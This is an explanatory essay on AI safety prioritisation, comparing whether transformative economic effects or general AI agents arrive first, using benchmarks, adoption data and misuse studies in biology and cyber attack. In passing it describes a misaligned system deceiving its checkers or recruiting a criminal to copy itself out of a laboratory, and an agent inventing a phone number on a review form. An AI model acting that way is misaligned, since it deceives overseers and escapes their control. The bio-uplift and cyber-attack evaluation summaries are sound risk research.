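# Setting AI safety priorities when it is unknown whether economic transformation or general AI agents come first

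## The two orderings and the choice they pose

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, through technical research on how AI systems behave and through governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the people who build and use them. The foundations, governments, AI laboratories and research groups that fund or direct this work have to commit money and staff before they know what form powerful AI will take. Much of their planning refers to one of two expected developments. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever kind of system causes the change. A general agent is a single AI system that can pursue goals on its own across nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, which makes it artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of an agent. Either could come years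 before the other, and the order affects which dangers appear first and which preparations are still useful when they do.

### An effect and an ability

Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a category based on impact, regardless of how closely a system resembles a human mind. AI could qualify in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then remakes civilisation. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could remake civilisation directly.

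This is a very high bar, and people tend to assume a lower one. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Other writers set the bar lower. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, includes any AI, even narrow systems, that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, propose three levels of transformation, and their scheme can include a technology that irreversibly changes one important domain,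 as nuclear weapons changed warfare and international relations without ever finding wide economic use. Anyone asking which development will come first has to set the bar beforehand, because a lower bar makes transformation more likely to come first by definition alone.

Researchers define general intelligence by what a system can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could beat the sample median on all ten without having any customers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the same view in 2023, requiring only the potential to substitute for human labour because legal, ethical and safety concerns may keep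 a capable system out of use.

Being able to do many tasks does not by itself make a system an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues' framework grades autonomy on a separate axis, so a system could be general and still do nothing until a person asks. This may not last long, because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points to economic and practical pressure to take humans out of the loop, which gives developers a reason to turn general capability into general agents once they have it.

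Karnofsky gives an example of transformation without a general agent. AI systems that learn to read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments could speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if they were useless at everything else.

In the opposite case, general agents arrive before the economy is transformed. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, describes a hypothetical system that resembles o3 but is far more competent. It finds any page it needs, and downloads and runs whatever code a task requires. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. The economy might still change slowly, because firms would have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise, and because society would refuse some uses outright,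 such as letting an AI run large medical experiments on people. The system is a slightly weak example of a general agent, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it could not learn new skills from experience and would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. But their point about firms and laws would also apply to a better system.

### The orderings and the cases between them

In the transformation-first ordering, narrow tools or AI services transform the world before a general agent exists. A narrow tool is built for one kind of task, such as designing proteins or recognising faces. An AI service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Many services may work together, an arrangement that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed as a route to very advanced AI.

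In the general-agent-first ordering, a general agent exists before the world has been transformed. The agent might speed up AI research so much that transformation follows within months, or it might exist for years while companies and public bodies slowly work out what to do with it.

Some cases fit neither ordering. The two developments could arrive so close together that nobody has time to act on the difference. General capability could also emerge only from a network of cooperating agents, none of which is general on its own. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this patchwork AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and warn that it may have no clear moment of arrival. In that case, the question of which development came first may have no answer.

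### Three dates

People who say a kind of AI "arrived" in some year may mean any of three dates: when the capability first existed, when its developer began using it internally, or when it had spread through the economy. Spread into products, firms and public bodies is called diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor stress the gap between the first date and the third. They separate the invention of AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products, and expect each to move at its own speed. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis give an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor built on them, and individuals who use such an editor to make simple apps.

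The middle date, when internal deployment begins, gets less attention. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed one is already doing useful work. It often has fewer safeguards than a public product and more access, for instance to the company's code or the tools for launching new training runs. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release because a company that uses its best model to speed up research is also deciding what the public will get later, and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, suggests that companies may test internal systems less thoroughly than released ones, but describes this comparison as speculative because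 outsiders can see little of what companies do internally.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the dates differed because fear of misuse held back the spread of a capability that its developer was already using. Anthropic made an early version of the model available for internal use on February 24, 2026, after an alignment review. On April 7 it published the model's system card, a long report on capabilities and risks. An online overview of the card notes that it was the first to be published without the model being made generally available commercially. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the decision to withhold general release to what attackers could have done with the model, which could find unknown flaws in nearly all major software.

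AI's dangers can begin at different times. A model with aims of its own could do damage from the first day its developer uses it internally. Outside criminals can misuse a model only once it has been released or stolen, and mass unemployment can occur only once AI is widely adopted. The two orderings also compare different kinds of dates, because a general agent counts as soon as it exists, while economic transformation counts only once its effects are felt. Slow adoption therefore makes it more likely, other things equal, that general agents come first, since it delays the transformation but not the invention of the agents.

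### Kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's four areas of risk, grouped by the kind of countermeasure each calls for.

- **Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues restrict it to cases where the user acts against the developer's intent.
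- **Misalignment** is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. A system might, for example, give confident answers that survive human checking although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.
- **Mistakes** are harms that neither the user nor the system foresaw. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it had no record that the line needed repair.
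- **Structural risk** is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single person or system at fault.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the risk areas overlap and leave things out. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they think ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes fairly well, and structural risks often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. This focus is reasonable for a laboratory, but a government or a funder cannot adopt it unchanged.

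DeepMind's scheme almost entirely leaves out power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over others. Suppose the head of an AI company, or a government that controls one, uses an obedient system to seize lasting power. This is not misuse in DeepMind's sense, because nobody has acted against the developer's intent. It is not misalignment, because the system did as it was told, and it is not structural, because one person's restraint would have prevented it. Power concentration therefore needs its own heading. Karnofsky describes how it could happen in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes. If AI compresses hundreds of years of technological progress into months, a lead of a few months could leave one country or coalition far stronger than all the others. He still thinks people generally overrate this concern relative to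 misalignment, and he also sees a danger in powerful capabilities spreading too widely too fast.

### Why the order changes what is worth doing

In December 2025, Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argued in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* that the order should be a research question in its own right. They reasoned that early changes affect who holds power, what tools are available and how people think about AI, and that each of these affects how later changes play out. A plan made for today's world may therefore work poorly in the world where the later danger arrives. Vaintrob made the point more bluntly on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that people often prepare for "present reality + AGI" and that, if that picture is wrong, most of the preparation could turn out nearly worthless.

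Three hypothetical paths illustrate the point. On the first, the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI. Institutions much like today's suddenly face superintelligent agents that may be beyond anyone's control. Forethought's priorities here are to prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown that would lengthen the critical period. Preparation for other transformations can mostly wait, because superintelligent systems could help with it.

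This is the fast version of the general-agent-first ordering. The advice to wait depends on that speed and on the superintelligence being aligned. If general agents exist for years without an intelligence explosion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, there is no superintelligence to hand the other problems to. None of Forethought's three paths covers that case.

The turbocharged economy reverses this order, with economic transformation coming first. AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth in many sectors, while people learn by trial and error to live with autonomous agents of roughly human level. Some people make vast fortunes while many others lose their jobs. Research accelerates but still needs humans, and an intelligence explosion comes only later. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, draws several priorities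 from this scenario. Knowing how to use huge amounts of automated cognitive labour well becomes very important. It also becomes more realistic to make plans that assume serious political will. And someone should prepare for governments that cannot keep up with private groups, or that stop acting in their citizens' interest. The scenario only narrowly counts as transformation-first, because its "human-level-ish" agents are close to being general agents, and under a slightly looser definition the two would arrive almost simultaneously.

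In the "epistemics first" ordering, AI first changes how people form beliefs and reach decisions. It becomes infrastructure for finding information and coordinating, and those who use it well understand their situation better than anyone can today. Forethought would lay the groundwork now for ambitious coordination, put less weight on plans that depend on how decisions are made today, and study how the change could go wrong, for example through assistants that mislead their users. A reader of Vaintrob's post added that a government with authoritarian leanings might get such tools first and use their strategic insight to entrench itself, without misinforming anyone. Vaintrob agreed that access matters as well as design.

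This path is also transformation-first, though the change may be too small to meet Muehlhauser's bar. Forethought compares its mature form to literacy, computers or liberal democracy, and computers at least have not met that bar. The argument about priorities does not depend on meeting it, because a much smaller shift in who holds power, or in what governments can foresee, could be enough to spoil a plan.

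Vaintrob and her co-authors argue that giving AGI all the attention because it is the largest danger, whatever happens before it, amounts to a bet on something close to the silent path. The bet makes sense if progress towards AGI is too fast for earlier technologies to spread, which they doubt because technology rarely advances in large jumps and today's systems already seem close to powering important changes. They also doubt that effort matters most on the silent path. Their argument supports the view that some change will likely precede AGI, but it does not establish that the change will be on the scale of the industrial revolution. They say they are more confident in the importance of the question than in their answers to it.

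A funder with a limited budget has to choose projects without knowing which ordering will occur, and some of the available work is useful under only one. Suppose the funder gives probability *p* to transformation-first. A project worth *V* under that ordering and nothing otherwise has an expected value of *pV*, so it beats a project worth *W* under both orderings only if *V* is greater than *W*/*p*. That means *V* must be more than twice *W* at even odds, and more than five times *W* if *p* is one in five. Nobody knows these numbers well. The funder could wait for better estimates, but legal frameworks and research programmes take years to build, and on the silent path the first unmistakable sign of the order might be the general agent itself.

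## Telling which ordering is under way

A funder who needs a value for *p* can start by checking how far each development has progressed. This requires defining each development, choosing indicators of capability and diffusion, and deciding which readings would support which ordering. The funder should make that last decision before anyone looks at the numbers.

### Definitions and indicators

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict definition of a general agent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, published in the magazine Asterisk, with three people who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do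 virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. A loose definition requires only that one system beat people at a wide variety of tasks when it can search the web and run code. The improved version of o3 that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined would arguably meet the loose definition but fail the strict one, because it could not learn from experience.

Economic transformation also needs a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, treat a qualitative change in the rate of GDP growth as a good proxy for any fundamental change in the economy. They also point out that growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. Someone who waits for a single year of very high growth could therefore miss a transformation altogether, and even a careful observer may recognise it only years after it began.

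Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay match each stage in the spread of AI with a kind of evidence. Benchmarks show what AI methods can do. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, show whether products help. Surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics track the slower adaptation of firms and institutions. Strong results at one stage do not imply strong results at the next. For example, a model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer, because practicing law involves more than answering exam questions.

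With both thresholds fixed, there are four possible combinations:

| One system meets the definition of a general agent | Growth shows a lasting break caused by AI | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | General-agent-first |
| No | Yes | Transformation-first |
| Yes | Yes | Whichever has the earlier date; neither ordering if the dates are very close |
| No | No | Neither yet; only the speed of each trend is informative |

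### What the capability indicators show

The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. METR's figures run from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR gave only a lower bound because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR also warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because of limited capacity.

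The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR (2026) reports that a larger task suite raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered its estimates for two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

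On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment that added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear on the ordering more directly than another doubling of the time horizon would, because a general agent has to handle work that can't be graded automatically.

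Data from real work point to a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview about four hours at the same success rate, and projections from benchmark scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting for this would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam, who is arguing against fast forecasts, adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October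 than those forecasts implied. But employees choose what to hand over, so the tasks may have become harder as the models improved.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models have mastered any one test. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The points do not correspond to any amount of work. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This is close to METR's trend, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both measures rely on benchmarks.

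Anthropic's models may be improving faster than this. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR found that scores on the company's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caution that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the industry-wide frontier has moved more steadily.

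Benchmark scores can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support. Neither score shows that Astra could do most people's jobs, and the Foundation does not claim that it is AGI.

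### What the adoption indicators show

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. This figure covers the whole economy but does not measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm that occasionally drafts an advertisement with a chatbot may count the same as one that has reorganised itself around agents. The figure can also be too low, because some employees use AI without telling their managers.

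McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax has stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's effect, because firms may spend for years before they benefit, and competition can pass the gains on to customers. "Any effect" also counts a trivial saving the same as a large one. Still, these figures suggest that big companies are expanding their use of agents faster than they are finding ways to profit from them.

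Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied output in software, one of the fields where AI has improved most. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Most of the extra activity evidently didn't lead to software that users wanted. Releases are a rough measure, since one may contain a trivial fix and another a year's work, and software that a firm builds for itself may not be counted. But using coding activity to measure AI's economic effect would have exaggerated it several times over.

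Narayanan and Kapoor warn against assuming that people use the AI they have access to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute slides cite early survey data in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These numbers are old and have probably risen. Newer surveys also need to be checked for how many hours people use AI and for what tasks.

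Economic statistics do not show a transformation either. In a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate.

### Whether advanced AI would also spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limits. Researchers herd around popular ideas, which slows invention. Products must be reliable as well as capable, and only then do firms begin to retrain staff and reorganise. Public institutions can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology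 despite its obvious drawbacks. AI also often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, so cheaper cognitive work does not necessarily increase final output.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of examples. Narayanan and Kapoor had surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal-risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project argues that these examples cover only the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. For example, a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking the hospital, while a hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to buy it, integrate it and train its staff.

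The two sides even read the evidence about doctors differently. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably asked about different things. Neither percentage measures how often the answer changed a patient's treatment, which a measure of transformation would need to include.

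The AI Futures argument depends on adoption by only AI laboratories, governments and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use AI, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers already rely on the company's models, mostly as assistants. If that use led to superintelligence, AI Futures expects the laboratories to use the superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI Futures acknowledges that factories and robots present more barriers, but thinks these can be overcome.

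Fast adoption in laboratories and slow adoption elsewhere would favour the general-agent-first ordering. Both camps expected gradual diffusion before strong AGI, as their Asterisk essay makes clear, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Adoption data from 2026, including the Census figure of 22%, therefore cannot settle the disagreement. A stronger test would be whether a much more capable system shortens the delay between a new ability and measurable output in ordinary firms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

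### Whether a system can be general in the laboratory

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI referred to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition describes the state of the world, which depends partly on what society lets an AI do, so no laboratory test could show whether a system meets it. In the joint essay, they call strong AGI a property of a system and its environment together, but their co-authors from *AI 2027* expect it to follow from current developments once AI fully automates AI research.

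The definition of "general agent" can reverse the apparent ordering. If a system counts as a general agent only after firms and laws have accommodated it, much of the economic change has to come first, so the definition makes it nearly impossible for general agents to come before economic transformation. That ordering remains possible if the definition depends only on the system itself.

The two sides also disagree on an empirical question that would matter even if everyone agreed on definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build strong AGI just by scaling up models in the laboratory, because AI will need to learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took over two decades of repeated deployment and improvement, since safety limited how quickly each round could expand. The AI Futures Project authors answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In their view, the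 delay shows how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that could improve. If a system learned an unfamiliar job from a handful of examples, without years of deployment, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting diffusion to come first.

For setting priorities, it is more useful to judge a system with the tools and permissions it would need, and to count a legal ban or a missing product as a barrier to diffusion. A law against AI-run medical trials would stop an AI from running them without making it less capable. The system is not always easy to separate from its environment. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 37 points because of the harness, the software around the model, which one could reasonably assign to either. Evaluators should therefore report the harness along with the score.

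### The joint forecasts against the record

The Asterisk essay contains several forecasts that both camps accepted in November 2025, including that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat expert humans on them. The essay said that even ARC-AGI-3 might saturate by 2027 or 2028. Astra's scores suggest that the forecast was right about the direction and perhaps too cautious about the speed. Saturation does not favour either camp, though, since Narayanan and Kapoor had always said that high scores would not make the corresponding jobs easy to automate.

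Both camps also said they would not be surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. It is too early to judge this forecast, but a 2026 test shows the kind of failure they had in mind. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000, but it forgot where the correct credentials were and invented a phone number for the review form. A human had to step in for one of these errors. A single trial cannot establish a failure rate, but the paper also cites work by several of the same researchers showing that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

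The most important joint forecast was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI not discovering new science independently. The part about scientific discovery may already be in doubt. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is a secondhand report from a commentator, and because a human collaborated on the proof, people can dispute whether the discovery was independent. If the proof stands, that distinction will reassure few people. However, computers can check mathematical proofs, so the result would be weaker evidence about AI's ability to do work that depends on judgment.

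In the joint essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, while his two co-authors from that project gave 2033 and 2035. A year later, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Such an explosion would almost certainly contradict the joint forecast. His change of view shows how an informed and worried observer reads the new evidence, but it is not a separate measurement. Mother Jones also notes that even most of those who fear extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely to be years away than months.

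The joint essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, but no joint set appears to have been published by December 2026. CRUX, the project behind the App Store test, comes closest. It runs agents on long, messy tasks in real settings. Its listed contributors have a range of expectations about AI, but they include no author of *AI 2027*, and the researchers do not present the project as the promised metrics. Such tests need careful reporting. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In another follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs.

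### The ordering under a strict and a loose definition

Under the strict definition, neither economic transformation nor general AI agents have arrived. The models that METR tested could not design a useful evaluation, and company data suggest that AI reliably handles only short pieces of real work. Growth and employment look ordinary. AI is improving at checkable tasks much faster than businesses and people are adopting it, so if its judgment and reliability soon catch up, general agents will probably arrive in an economy much like today's. If they lag for decades, narrower tools will have time to transform the economy first. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards this second outcome, writing that transformative effects will probably appear long before AI is fully humanlike. The evidence does not yet justify much confidence in either ordering, and results on judgment and reliability would change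 the odds more than another saturated benchmark would.

Under the loose definition, the general-agent-first ordering is arguably already under way. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI, and Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning one with very uneven abilities. Models have improved a lot since then, while economic statistics show no break from earlier trends. But a system can meet this definition and still be unable to run a long project without supervision. A funder who adopts the loose definition should raise the probability of general-agent-first, but not assume that the dangers people associate with strong AGI have arrived.

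## Guarding against misuse when narrow tools come first

An AI system that is poor at almost everything else could still help someone cause a disaster, because that person may need help with only one task. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* concludes that if AI keeps improving unevenly, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

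Slow adoption of AI gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect the economy to change gradually, concede this in their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker can skip the retraining, reorganisation and regulation that delay firms and hospitals. Adoption surveys and growth figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk of misuse, which depends much more on who can obtain a capable model.

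In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term concerns because they depend heavily on software, could do great damage and are becoming easier to acquire. He acknowledges that his ratings are intuitive, and he considers war the bigger threat overall. Persuasion may be another early capability, though its political uses call for different defences.

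### Biology

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose or design an agent, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and produce and release the result. AI can help with design and give advice about the other steps, but it cannot supply the materials and only partly replaces hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts AI as real help only when it makes an untrained person competent at the practical work. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the physical barriers still matter but are weakening, partly because some suppliers of synthetic DNA do not screen their orders.

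Specialised biological tools, which design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, mostly extend what skilled people can do, whereas general language models mostly give people with less training access to existing knowledge. Participants at a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) drew much the same distinction.

The evidence on specialised tools consists of counts and expert ratings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the two organisations rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they warrant case-by-case follow-up. Of the tools that the analysis classed as potentially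 dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, which is eight of 13 if that class is the Red group. These ratings describe what the tools could contribute in expert hands, and do not show that anyone has used one to make a more dangerous pathogen.

Steph Guerra, who led a RAND roadmap on guarding against AI bioweapons, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She worries more about open tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Rules written for chatbots may not cover the open tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that reporting requirements often apply only above a certain amount of training computation, and nobody knows how well computation predicts a biological tool's risk.

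The two categories are also starting to merge. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that agents built on language models can already choose and operate some specialised tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about protein design. If agents get better at this, people with little training could use tools that today require an expert.

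Trials that measure what people can do with AI have mostly tested general language models. Much of the case for worrying about narrow tools therefore rests on systems that are neither narrow nor, strictly speaking, general agents. The trials support the claim that misuse could precede general agents, but they do not show that narrow tools will transform the economy first.

The largest laboratory trial found that access to language models had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others also had leading language models without the safety classifiers that normally block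 dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most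 helpful resource, perhaps because video shows cell handling more clearly than text does.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those models are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. It also tested only novices, so it cannot show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree.

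Novices gained far more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill is a serious bottleneck for beginners. Test scores had not shown this bottleneck. Before the laboratory trial began, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

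### Computer security

Someone attacking a computer network has to get in, find weaknesses, move between machines and reach the target before anyone intervenes. Software can attempt each of these stages, and none is equivalent to laboratory work, so AI could make them all easier.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well AI agents can carry out cyber attacks on two simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for the company attack, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial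 one in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten.

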